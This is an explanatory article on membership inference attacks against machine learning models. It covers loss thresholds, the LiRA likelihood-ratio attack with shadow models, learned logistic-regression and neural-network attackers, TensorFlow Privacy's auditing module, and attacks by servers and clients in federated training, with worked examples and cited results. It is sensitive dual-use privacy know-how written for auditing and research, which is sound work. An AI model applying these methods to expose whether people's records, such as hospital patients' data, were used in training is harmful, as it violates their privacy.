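*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical argument for using a single cut-off on the loss. It compares how likely training would be to produce the attacked model with the record in the training set and without it. It assumes that training produces a model with probability proportional to e^(−total loss/T), where T describes how random the training is. Adding a record to the training set then multiplies the model's probability, before normalisation, by e^(−loss/T), where the loss is the model's loss on that record. A lower loss is therefore stronger evidence that the model trained on the record, and the best rule is to call the record a member when its loss is below a constant.

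This derivation leaves out a correction that varies from model to model. Ye and colleagues conclude that the cut-off should depend on the model, and they design attacks in which it also depends on the record.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 how much the attack's success depends on the record. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had standard protections against overfitting and classified 92% of new images correctly. The loss attacker had a balanced accuracy of 60% against it but was good mainly at spotting non-members.

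To find out why, they trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. For individual images, they compared the losses of models that had trained on the image with those of models that hadn't. An ordinary, easy image has a low loss either way. An unusual image that is easy to memorise has a high loss when left out and a very low one when included. Some images are hard to fit and keep a fairly high loss even after training.

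Many of the images with the lowest losses are easy ones that the target model never saw, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. A very high loss is much better evidence of non-membership, because training on the image would usually have lowered the loss.

Jebreel and Sánchez attacked ten differently trained models on four data sets, using a single threshold for all records. The AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, but at an FPR of 0.1% the attacker never found more than 0.16% of members, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

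The same problem complicates Khalil and colleagues' finding that the records still exposed in models that generalise well are often outliers. They looked at the members identified by their loss at an FPR of 1%, and many were odd pictures, such as a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a blue sky. That is surprising if the lowest losses mostly belong to easy images, and they didn't use shadow models to check what each picture's loss would have been if the model hadn't trained on it. Carlini and colleagues have stronger evidence for the same conclusion. They added 1,000 out-of-place images at a time to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured how differently models behaved when trained with and without each one. Deliberately mislabelled images were the most exposed, and ordinary CIFAR-10 images were the least.

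### LiRA, step by step

Carlini and colleagues' answer, LiRA, still compares one number with a cut-off. The number is different, though: it measures how unusual the target's behaviour on a record is, given how models normally behave on that same record. To test one record:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains many shadow models on random samples of it. Half of the samples include the record and half leave it out.
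2. The attacker asks each shadow model for its confidence p in the record's true class and rescales it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the φ values from the models that trained on the record, and another to the values from the models that didn't. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. The attacker asks the target model for its confidence in the record and rescales it in the same way.
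5. The membership score is the height of the "with" curve at that value, divided by the height of the "without" curve.

A score above 1 means that the target behaves more like a model that trained on the record. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this kind of ratio is the best possible test at any given FPR. LiRA only approximates this test, because it uses the model's confidence alone and estimates the curves from a limited number of shadow models. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) gives the score as the logarithm of the ratio, which ranks records in the same order.

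The rescaling matters because neither the confidences, which bunch up near 0 and 1, nor the losses form a bell curve. After rescaling, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes 2.94 and 0.999 becomes 6.91, and the values are roughly bell-shaped.

Suppose the target model gives a confidence of 0.95 to each of two pictures, one ordinary and one unusual. The shadow-model figures below are invented, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1.

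| | Ordinary picture | Unusual picture |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the target | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Target's rescaled confidence φ | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Average φ of shadow models without the picture | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Average φ of shadow models with the picture | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.86 | about 2,400 |

If a model gives an ordinary picture and an unusual one the same confidence of 0.95, a loss attacker can't distinguish them. LiRA rates the ordinary picture as slightly more likely to be a non-member, because models are confident about it whether or not they have trained on it. A model that had never seen the unusual picture would very rarely be that confident about it, so the same score is strong evidence that the picture was in the training data.

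Carlini and colleagues measured what each part of the attack adds on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%. The plain loss attacker found 0.0% of members. Giving each image its own cut-off, near the midpoint between its average losses with and without training, raised this to 1.7%. Rescaling the confidence raised it to 1.9%, and comparing the two bell curves to 5.6%. Finally, querying the target on 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image, since models often train on such copies, raised the TPR to 8.4%.

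Balanced accuracy improved much less, from 59.4% for the loss attacker to 63.8% for LiRA. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6% of members at the same false positive rate. On a language model trained on Wikipedia text, it found only 1.4%, barely more than older attacks that also adjust for each record's difficulty.

### The cost of LiRA and its cheaper variants

Most of the attack's computation goes into training shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-10, and each took about six minutes to train, so training them one after another would take roughly 26 hours. The attacker can use the same models for every record in one large pool by training each model on a random half of it, so that each record is in the training data of about half of the models. The gains in attack performance taper off beyond about 64 models.

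A harder problem is that the attacker has to know which records to test before training the shadow models. Offline LiRA avoids this because the attacker can train the models in advance, without those records. The attacker then fits a single bell curve to estimate how often a model that was not trained on the record would be at least as confident as the target. In the invented example, the estimate is about 52% for the ordinary picture and 0.004% for the unusual one.

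Offline LiRA doesn't account for how a model behaves after training on the record, and studies disagree on how much this weakens the attack. Carlini and colleagues report that, with the same number of shadow models, the offline version had a TPR at most 20% lower than the online version at an FPR of 0.1%. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger drop on CIFAR-10, where the online version identified 10.3% of members and the offline version 3.3%.

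An attacker with few shadow models can estimate one variance for all records and a separate mean for each. Carlini and colleagues found that this works better with fewer than 64 models, which give too few values to estimate each record's own variance. With 1,024 models, the attack found 7.9% of members using a shared variance and 8.4% using separate variances.

Ye and colleagues train models without the record, as offline LiRA does, but instead of fitting a curve, they set each record's cut-off so that a chosen share of those models' losses falls below it. With 256 models, the smallest share they can choose is one in 256, or about 0.4%, so the method can't aim for an FPR of 0.1%. They also propose an attack that uses distillation, training the comparison models to imitate the target's outputs, so that the cut-off reflects the particular model under attack.

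According to Jebreel and Sánchez, some newer attacks beat LiRA when the attacker can train only a few shadow models, but none does with more than about 128.

LiRA can still work when the shadow models differ somewhat from the target. Carlini and colleagues attacked a publicly available CIFAR-10 model and identified about 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. With shadow models of a similar but different network design, they identified about 4%. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' training data shared no records with the target's. It was weaker when that data came from a different source, so it may be less effective against a hospital's model if the attacker has only another hospital's records.

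### How well LiRA works on better-trained models

LiRA's success depends largely on how the target model was trained. Jebreel and Sánchez ran online LiRA against three CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared the results at an FPR of 0.1%. Transfer learning, in the last row, means starting from a model already trained on a large collection of other images.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members found by online LiRA | Members found by offline LiRA |
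|---|---|---|---|
| Setup copied from Carlini and colleagues | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| The same, plus transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The more accurate models leaked less, and offline LiRA did no better than guessing against the last one. Carlini and colleagues had found instead that their more accurate CIFAR-10 models were more vulnerable. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Carlini and colleagues varied network size as well as training, and larger networks leaked more.

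The set of records LiRA flags as training data also changes from one run to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack 12 times on the second model in the table, changing only the random seed and aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. On average, two runs agreed on about half of the records that either one flagged. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 different records at least once but only 367 every time. The overall ranking of records by vulnerability was much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. A single run of LiRA is therefore more useful for estimating which kinds of record are at risk than for producing a definitive list of them.

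## How do logistic-regression and neural-network attackers learn to recognise members?

Logistic-regression and MLP attackers learn from examples how a model's outputs indicate membership, whereas a threshold attacker relies on a person to decide which quantity to measure and whether high or low values point to membership. The attacker collects a model's outputs for records whose status it already knows, labels each record 1 for a member or 0 for a non-member, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the outputs. It then runs a new record through the target model and passes the outputs to the classifier, which returns a membership score.

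### Building the attack training set

Each row of the attack training set holds a model's output for one record, plus a label. Shokri and colleagues take these outputs from their shadow models. Each model's own training records give the rows labelled 1, and an equal number of held-out records give the rows labelled 0. For the Texas hospital data, they trained 10 shadow models on 10,000 records each, so the attack training set had 200,000 rows. None of the shadow models' records came from the target's training set. Shokri and colleagues call this the worst case for the attacker, who would do even better if the two sets overlapped.

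Some attackers know a few real members and don't need shadow models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SecurityNet*, gathered 910 image classifiers that other people had trained and published. They assumed that the attacker held part of each model's training set and used the matching test set as non-members. The colluding participant in the NIST exercise gave the attacker the same kind of help. A hospital that takes part in federated training also knows some members, since its own records are used to train the global model.

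An auditor who works for the model's owner has the complete list of members, so the auditor can take all of the attack classifier's training rows from the target model itself. The classifier then doesn't have to transfer from a shadow model to the target. It usually does at least as well as one trained with shadow models, so this kind of audit may find more leakage than an outsider using the same method could.

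### Why fitting and scoring need separate records

An experimenter who scores an attacker on the rows used to fit it can get a high AUC even if the target model leaks nothing. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour attacker, which stores the whole attack training set and gives each new record the label of the most similar stored row. If the experimenter scores it on the stored rows, each row's nearest neighbour is itself, so the AUC is 1 whatever the target's outputs contain.

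Other attackers overfit less, depending on how many parameters (weights and constants) they have. A logistic regression with two features has three parameters. Each network that Shokri and colleagues used against a model with 100 classes has 6,594, with 100 probabilities as input and a hidden layer of 64 units.

An experimenter with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members might fit the attacker on 700 of each and score it on the remaining 300, but that leaves few non-members for measuring the TPR at a low FPR. With five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter instead divides the records into five parts, fits the attacker on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Every record then gets a score from an attacker fitted without its label. The five attackers differ slightly, so their scores are not perfectly comparable, but this matters little with a few thousand records.

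### Logistic regression, with one record worked through

A logistic-regression attacker multiplies each measured quantity (a feature) by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

membership score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting chooses b and the weights to give the correct labels as much probability as possible, by minimising the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). This is the loss from the first section, with "member" and "non-member" as the two classes. It has no false minima, so fitting the same rows again gives the same weights, whereas refitting a neural network can give different ones. Typical features are the loss, the entropy, the highest probability, whether the prediction was right, or the target's whole list of probabilities.

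In the invented example below, the attacker uses two features, the record's loss on the target model and its average loss on shadow models that never trained on it. The second feature measures how hard the record is to predict. The fitted constant is −1, and the weights are −4 on the target model's loss and +4 on the average shadow loss.

| Record | Status | Loss on the target | Average loss on shadow models | z | Membership score |
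|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | non-member | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.96 | 0.28 |
| E | member | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| F | member | 0.60 | 2.00 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| G | non-member | 2.00 | 2.10 | −0.60 | 0.35 |

For record E, z = −1 − (4 × 0.05) + (4 × 0.60) = 1.2, so the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If E's loss on the target had been 0.1 higher, z would have been 0.8 and the score 0.69.

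The score can be read as a probability of membership only if the candidates have the same share of members as the attack training set. When half the rows are members, a score of 0.77 corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1. If the attacker uses the same classifier on a population with 99 non-members for every member, those odds have to be divided by 99, and the chance that E is a member is about 3%. This correction doesn't affect the AUC because it leaves the records in the same order.

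### With one feature, logistic regression is a threshold

Suppose the loss is the only feature, so that z = b + w × loss. If w is negative, a record with a lower loss has a higher z. It also has a higher membership score, because 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) rises with z. The logistic regression then ranks all the records exactly as a threshold attacker does when it treats a low loss as a sign of membership.

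The AUC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly. If w is negative, the two attackers rank records in the same order, so they have the same AUC and the same ROC curve. If w is positive, the ranking is reversed and the AUC is one minus the threshold attacker's. If w is zero, every record gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. The size of a nonzero w has no effect on the ROC curve or the AUC.

Fitting the logistic regression gives the attacker a direction and a cut-off. With b = 1 and w = −2, the score passes 0.5 where the loss is 0.5, so the attacker calls a record a member when its loss is below 0.5. A threshold attacker with labelled data could find a cut-off directly. The fitted direction can be wrong if the attack training set is small or the shadow models behave unlike the target, and the logistic regression then does worse than a threshold whose direction a person has chosen sensibly.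 So if an experiment reports a higher AUC for logistic regression on the loss alone than for a threshold on the loss, the two attackers must have scored different records or different models.

Any gain has to come from combining features. In the table, the loss alone ranks the members E and F above G but below D, for an AUC of 0.5. The average shadow loss alone also has an AUC of 0.5, whether high or low values are taken as the sign of membership. Together they separate the members perfectly. The attacker classifies a record as a member when its loss on the target is at least 0.25 below its average loss on the shadow models, so the cut-off on the loss is higher for harder records. An attacker can also add a feature for each class that is 1 for records of that class and 0 for all others. This gives every class its own cut-off, like the class-by-class thresholds in the previous section.

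Adding a feature usually helps an attacker little if it ranks records much as the existing features do. For example, confidence and loss rank records similarly. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that a linear classifier can pick out strongly exposed members, but most of its tests use a simple confidence threshold because this is nearly as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow models.

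### The neural-network attacker

An MLP attacker puts at least one layer of hidden units between the features and the score. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output layer then combines the hidden units' outputs in the same way that a logistic regression combines features. Without the step that replaces negative values with zero, the network would be equivalent to a logistic regression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

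An MLP attacker starts from random weights and is trained like the target model, with "member" and "non-member" as the classes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave their attacker two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and trained it for 50 passes over the attack training set. The result depends on the initial weights, the size of the weight updates and the number of passes, so a weak result can mean that the target leaks little or that the attacker was badly trained.

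Shokri and colleagues train a separate attack network for each class of the target, because the target's probabilities look different for different true classes. A record's true class determines which network judges the target's probabilities for it. For the Texas hospital model, this spreads the 200,000 rows over 100 networks, an average of 2,000 each, and networks for rare procedures get fewer. Precision was above 0.6 for most procedures, above 0.7 for half, and above 0.85 for more than 20. Shokri and colleagues also trained a working attacker by giving the attack training set to Google's commercial prediction service, without knowing what kind of classifier it would build.

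*ML-Leaks* describes a much smaller attacker, which trains one shadow model and one attack network for all classes. The network has 64 hidden units and takes only three inputs, the three highest probabilities in descending order. It has 386 weights and constants, while the attacker of Shokri and colleagues has about 659,000 across its 100 networks for a target with 100 classes.

The two designs did about equally well against a CIFAR-100 classifier. Both had a precision of 0.95. The single network found 95% of members, and the per-class networks, trained on the outputs of ten shadow models, found 94%. Using ten shadow models instead of one for the small network made no noticeable difference on the four data sets where *ML-Leaks* reports the comparison.

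The CIFAR-100 classifier was an easy target, however, because it correctly classified practically all of its training images but only 22% of new ones. An attacker could have reached a precision of about 0.82 without any training by calling every correctly classified image a member. The networks did outperform that simple rule, but this experiment can't show which design is better when the signal is weak.

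The small network can also learn from a shadow model trained on unrelated data, because the three highest probabilities mean the same thing for any classifier. *ML-Leaks* reports that an attacker using a shadow model trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic found 93% of the members of a CIFAR-100 image classifier's training set, with a precision of 0.94. Transfer failed for other pairs of data sets. The researchers plotted the three probabilities and found that members and non-members fell on either side of a shared boundary for a pair where transfer worked, but formed no clear clusters for a pair where it failed.

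Not knowing the type of the target model weakens the attack more. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, was a poor shadow model for a neural network. The attacker in *ML-Leaks* therefore trains a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same data and pools their labelled outputs. Against a neural network or a logistic regression, the pooled attacker did about as well as one that knew the target's type. Against a random forest, its precision fell from 1.00 to 0.94.

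### A rule that a threshold cannot express

A network is useful when membership doesn't simply become more likely as some measured quantity rises or falls. Label smoothing could produce such a pattern. With ten classes and a common setting, it pushes the confidence on training records toward 0.91. Suppose that members gather around that value, while non-members are either less confident because they are hard, or more confident because they are very easy. A small network with the confidence p as its only input and two hidden units can learn this:

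h₁ = p − 0.86 if that is positive, otherwise 0

h₂ = p − 0.91 if that is positive, otherwise 0

z = 200h₁ − 400h₂ − 5

The first unit makes the score rise once the confidence passes 0.86, and the second makes it fall again after 0.91. Here are eight invented records:

| Confidence | Status | h₁ | h₂ | z | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | non-member | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | non-member | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.01 |
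| 0.89 | member | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | member | 0.04 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.92 | member | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.93 | member | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.97 | non-member | 0.11 | 0.06 | −7 | below 0.01 |
| 0.99 | non-member | 0.13 | 0.08 | −11 | below 0.01 |

The network ranks all four members above all four non-members, so its AUC is 1. Confidence ranks every member above two non-members and below the other two, so a threshold on it has an AUC of 0.5. A logistic regression on the confidence also has an AUC of 0.5, whatever its fitted weight.

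A logistic regression could match the MLP if someone added the distance from 0.91 as a feature. It could also do so with the confidence and the loss together, because the loss is a curved function of the confidence, so a weighted sum of the two can have its maximum or minimum at 0.91. The weights would have to be in the thousands. But a person would have to think of the feature first, while the MLP can find the band around 0.91 from labelled examples if it has enough of them.

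### How many examples a network needs

Extra inputs make it harder for the attacker to learn. Zhang and colleagues attacked published classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The MLP attacker did poorly when it received all 1,000 probabilities, even on models with a large accuracy gap. When it received only the three highest, its AUC rose by 5.1% on average, and it did almost as well as a threshold on the modified entropy. With 1,000 inputs, the first layer has 64,000 weights, compared with 192 for three inputs, and nearly all of the extra probabilities are close to zero.

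On published classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the MLP attacker was mostly no better than random guessing, while a threshold on the modified entropy reached an AUC of about 0.565. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low AUCs to the published models being more accurate and less overfitted than those that researchers train for attack experiments. That doesn't explain why the threshold did better than the network. One possible reason is that the modified entropy uses the true class, while Zhang and colleagues describe their network as learning from the probabilities alone.

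*Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (Liu, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner demonstration, using an attack on published statistics rather than on a trained model. The data are the locations of tweets posted in Milan. A publisher divides the city into 96 areas and releases a table of how many of 2,000 people were in each area in each hour, with random noise added to every count to achieve differential privacy. The attacker knows where one person was and wants to know whether the table includes that person. Only the cells for places and hours where the person was present are useful, because including the person raises each of those counts by one.

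The simplest version has an attacker who knows everybody else's movements and subtracts them from the table. Each useful cell then contains just noise if the person is a non-member, and one plus noise if the person is a member. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to combine the cells:

- The one-threshold rule adds up the cells and compares the total with a cut-off.
- The two-threshold rule compares each cell with its own cut-off, counts how many cells pass, and compares that count with a second cut-off.

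Unlike the band rule from the eight-record example, the two-threshold rule doesn't look for a value between two cut-offs. It counts the cells above a cut-off, so one extreme value can't outweigh the others. Suppose a member has five useful cells, which contain 0.8, 1.3, 0.9, 1.4 and −6.0 after the subtraction. A non-member's cells average 0 and a member's average 1, so a sensible cut-off is 0.5 for one cell and 2.5 for the total. The total is −1.6, so the one-threshold rule wrongly classifies the record as a non-member. But four of the five cells are above 0.5, so the two-threshold rule correctly classifies it as a member.

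The two-threshold rule does better with Laplace noise, which occasionally produces extreme values, while the one-threshold rule, which adds the cells up, does better with Gaussian noise, where extreme values are rare. With 60 useful cells and the amount of Laplace noise Liu and colleagues used, an attacker who knows everybody else's movements should be right about 91% of the time with the one-threshold rule and about 96% with the two-threshold rule.

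They then trained an MLP attacker with one hidden layer, which had one unit per useful cell. They prove that a network of this size can approximate either rule. They trained it on shadow tables made from other people's movements, with the target person added to half of the tables.

| Shadow tables in the attack training set | What the MLP learned | Accuracy with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | the one-threshold rule | 1 to 2 points below the one-threshold rule |
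| 200,000 | the two-threshold rule | level with the two-threshold rule |

After training on 2,000 tables, the network's weights into the hidden units were all roughly equal and the constants were near zero, so every unit was adding up the same 60 cells. After 200,000 tables, each unit had a large weight on one cell, a constant that acted as that cell's cut-off, and weights near zero on all the others. The small shortfall with 2,000 tables is a sign of overfitting, since the network had at least 3,600 weights to fit. The attackers with fixed rules hardly changed with 100 times as many tables, because they only had to estimate a few averages.

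Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies of location data trained their networks on just 400 tables. Those studies would have underestimated the leakage wherever the publisher used Laplace noise, and their results would not have revealed the error because the network still beat random guessing. Song and Mittal warn that relying only on neural-network attackers may severely underestimate the risk, and training on too few tables is one way this can happen.

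The figure of 200,000 is specific to this problem and would change with the number of cells, the kind of noise or the network. Liu and colleagues suggest that attackers with less data could generate synthetic records, or train the network first on public data with the same kind of noise and then adjust it on a small set of relevant records. They expect the finding to extend to other cases with many protected observations of one person, such as repeated measurements of a record's loss. An attacker who follows a record through many rounds of federated training is in a similar position.

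### TensorFlow Privacy's standard set of attackers

Many published comparisons of threshold, logistic-regression and MLP attackers use a testing module that Google added in June 2020 to TensorFlow Privacy, its library for training models with differential privacy. Song and Marn (2020), in *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*, present it as a way for developers to check their own classifiers (this is Google's Shuang Song, not the Liwei Song who worked with Mittal). They had found that differential privacy, designed for worst cases, can make models much less accurate, and they wanted a test that didn't require retraining. The tests need only the model's outputs, not its weights (VentureBeat, *Google releases experimental TensorFlow module that tests the privacy of AI models*).

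The developer supplies the model's outputs for the training records and a set of test records, as losses, entropies, probabilities or logits (the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities). The module offers six attackers. Two are thresholds, one on the loss or a similar quantity and one on the entropy. The other four, a logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour attacker, learn from labelled rows. The module reports an AUC and an advantage for each, so researchers can compare attackers without writing their own, and their results are labelled the same way across papers. According to TensorFlow, the tests moved into a separate package, tensorflow-empirical-privacy, with version 0.9.0 in February 2024.

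The module uses the target model instead of training shadow models. The developer knows which records are members, so the module fits the attacker on some of the target's labelled outputs and scores the others. Because the attacker is trained and tested on the same model's outputs, it loses nothing to differences between a shadow model and the target. The test takes minutes, whereas LiRA can take a day.

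Because the shortcut skips shadow models, the module has no equivalent of the average shadow loss in the example with records D to G, and it can't make the comparison that LiRA relies on. A developer who gets a low AUC from all six attackers has therefore tested the model only against people who know a lot about its members but nothing about how hard each record is.

*Attacks against Machine Learning Privacy (Part 2)* (Boenisch, 2021) demonstrates the module on a simple image network. Boenisch trained the network centrally on CIFAR-10 for ten passes, with almost no protection against overfitting, then ran the threshold and logistic-regression attackers. The module also repeated both attacks on subsets of the records, called slices: one for each of the ten classes, one for correctly classified images and one for misclassified images.

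| Records | Members and non-members | Best attacker | AUC | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 of each | logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Misclassified only | 2,889 of each | logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Boenisch suggests that the attacker may learn that an image the model misclassifies probably wasn't in its training data. This rule can help on the full set, but it can't explain the result for misclassified images, because it treats them all the same. The attacker must be using how wrong the model is on each image. This probably works because training has already moved the model's outputs for misclassified members some way toward the right answer, while the model can be confidently wrong about an image it wasn't trained on.

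The logistic regression's lead is also hard to interpret. The summary prints only the best attacker for each group, so it doesn't show how far behind the threshold attacker was. The overall winner is the highest of 26 results (two attackers on 13 groups of records), and the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. With 2,889 images on each side, random variation is far too small to explain an AUC of 0.69, but it could matter in a group with only a few dozen records, such as a rare diagnosis at one hospital.

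The MLP is not always the best of the trained attackers. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) used the module on a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model had trained on 8,066 summaries from which names and similar details had been removed. Of the nearest-neighbour attacker, the MLP and the random forest, the random forest did best, with an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47. A random forest decides through chains of cut-offs, so it too can learn that members lie between two bands of non-members, and it often needs less tuning than a network. To get an unbiased figure for the best of several attackers, an auditor should choose it on one set of records and measure it on another.

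## What can an attacker see during federated training?

The attacks in the previous sections mostly target one finished model. Federated training produces a new global model every round, plus a client model from each participating hospital or phone, so an insider can test the same record dozens or hundreds of times.

### Four positions

| Attacker | What it can test a record on | Whose members it can look for |
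|---|---|---|
| Server in ordinary federated averaging | every client model and every global model | one named client's |
| Client | every global model | any other client's |
| Outsider with query access | outputs of the final global model | anyone's in the federation |
| Server under secure aggregation | every global model, but no client model | anyone's in the federation |

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' models and hides the individual ones. The last column follows a rule from *Cronus* (2019). If the attacker tests one party's update, a member is a record from that party, and if it tests the combined update, a member is a record from any party. A client can also rule out its own records, so in a federation of two, any other member it finds must belong to the other client.

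Bai and colleagues also consider an eavesdropper who intercepts messages between a client and the server. An eavesdropper who captures a hospital's uploads sees what the server sees from that hospital. Most studies assume that insiders are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but analyse whatever they receive.

### Whose record counts as a member?

Learning which client holds a record can expose more than learning only that the record was used in training. In Bai and colleagues' example, several hospitals train a model together to diagnose COVID-19. Knowing that a patient's record is in the training data reveals something about her health, and knowing which hospital supplied it also suggests where she lives.

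Identifying which hospital trained on a record is harder than telling whether any hospital in the federation did, because the non-members now include other clients' training records. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these from records outside the federation. The global model has trained on the other clients' records too, so its losses on them tend to resemble its losses on members. An experiment that takes all its non-members from outside the federation tests whether an attacker can tell that a record was used in the federation, not whether it can identify the hospital.

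Client membership means whether a particular client took part in training, which *Res-MIA* (2026) calls "user-level" membership. A phone's participation may be sensitive, but hospitals often announce theirs, as the four cancer centres did.

Subject membership concerns a person whose records may be spread over several clients, such as a patient treated at two hospitals. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested an attack on it using handwritten characters from 3,500 people. They spread the images of 1,750 writers across 16 clients and left the other writers out of training. The attacker had samples of each person's handwriting, but not the ones used in training. It labelled a writer a member if any of their samples had a low enough loss on the final model, and it classified 82% of writers correctly. It found 89% of the members,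 which implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the non-members.

The same attack failed on Shakespeare's plays, where each character was a subject and the model predicted the next letter. Its accuracy was 50%, probably because the characters use the alphabet in much the same way. An attacker can therefore detect subject membership only if people's data differ.

### Why rounds matter

In each round, a client's training lowers the loss on its own records and averaging undoes part of the change, so loss changes differently across rounds for members than for non-members. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* that client models' confidence on CIFAR-10 rose faster for members than for non-members, with a clear difference soon after the tenth round.

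A threshold attacker can reduce this path to its slope, the average change per round along the best-fitting straight line. With five rounds, the slope is the sum of the five confidences multiplied by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Here are four invented records:

| Record | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.165 |
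| Easy member | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.034 |
| Hard non-member | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.065 |
| Easy non-member | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.027 |

An attacker with only the final model ranks the easy non-member above the ordinary member. An attacker who uses the slope avoids this error, because the slope compares each record with its own earlier values, which partly adjusts for difficulty without shadow models. But this attacker ranks the easy member below the hard non-member, because the model was already confident about the easy member in the first round. Both attackers order three of the four member/non-member pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75.

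A logistic-regression attacker can use the five confidences as features and learn a weight for each. Weights of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1.2 add the slope to the final confidence. With these weights, both members (1.115 and 1.024) score higher than both non-members (0.615 and 0.987), so the AUC is 1. The slope alone is equivalent to a logistic regression with weights fixed in advance.

An MLP attacker takes the same list and can also learn non-linear rules, such as counting the rounds in which the loss fell. Suri and colleagues tested a threshold attack on that count, and it did only slightly better than a threshold on the final model's loss.

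Even three measurements at each of 100 rounds give an attacker 300 features, and a neural network with that many inputs needs many labelled examples. A client can use its own training and held-out records as examples, but an honest server usually has no records of its own.

### Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr: all rounds in one network

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) was the first white-box study of these attackers. Its attacker is a neural network that takes a record's loss, true class, layer outputs and gradients (the weight changes the record would cause in training), each measured at five points in training. Separate parts of the network process each kind of measurement across all five points, and a final part combines their outputs into one membership score.

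Gradient size can reveal membership because training pushes members' gradients towards zero. On shopping records, the gradient's size shrank during training for members but not for non-members.

Four clients trained together, each sending its model to the server after one pass over its data. The table shows how often the attacker was right when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members.

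| Model under attack | Server's accuracy | Client's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Texas hospital procedures | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| Shopping styles | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The server did better in every case because it had each client's model before averaging. Observing later rounds also helped. Against AlexNet, the server was right 57.4% of the time when it observed five passes between 5 and 25, and 85.1% when it observed five between 100 and 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a network learns features common to the whole data set first and the outliers later.

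This attacker was unusually well informed because it trained on half of the target's members and had to classify the others. In the CIFAR-100 tests with a client as the attacker, the clients' training sets also overlapped, so several clients could have trained on the same image. That probably made the image easier to detect than a record that only one hospital holds.

### Chang and colleagues: a slope and a cut-off

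Chang and colleagues designed their attack so that a client could check its own exposure during training. Clients usually compute the loss and confidence on their records anyway, so calculating the slope takes little extra computation. On CIFAR-10, it took about 1.2 seconds of processor time per round, against 860 seconds for attacks that compute every record's gradient. The client needs non-members to set the cut-off. With 500 of them, the attack found 5.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.5%, close to the 6.5% it found with 5,000. With 100, it found only 0.5%, no better than guessing.

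The main experiments split each data set evenly among four clients. Each client trained on 30% of its share and used another 30% as non-members. The next table compares the slope of the confidence with the loss on the last model alone.

| Model under attack | AUC, final loss | AUC, slope | TPR at 2% FPR, final loss | TPR at 2% FPR, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, global | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.3% | 9.8% |
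| CIFAR-100, global | 0.93 | 0.95 | 15.3% | 49.6% |
| Texas hospital procedures, global | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 34.1% |
| Simple medical images, global | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0% | 1.9% |

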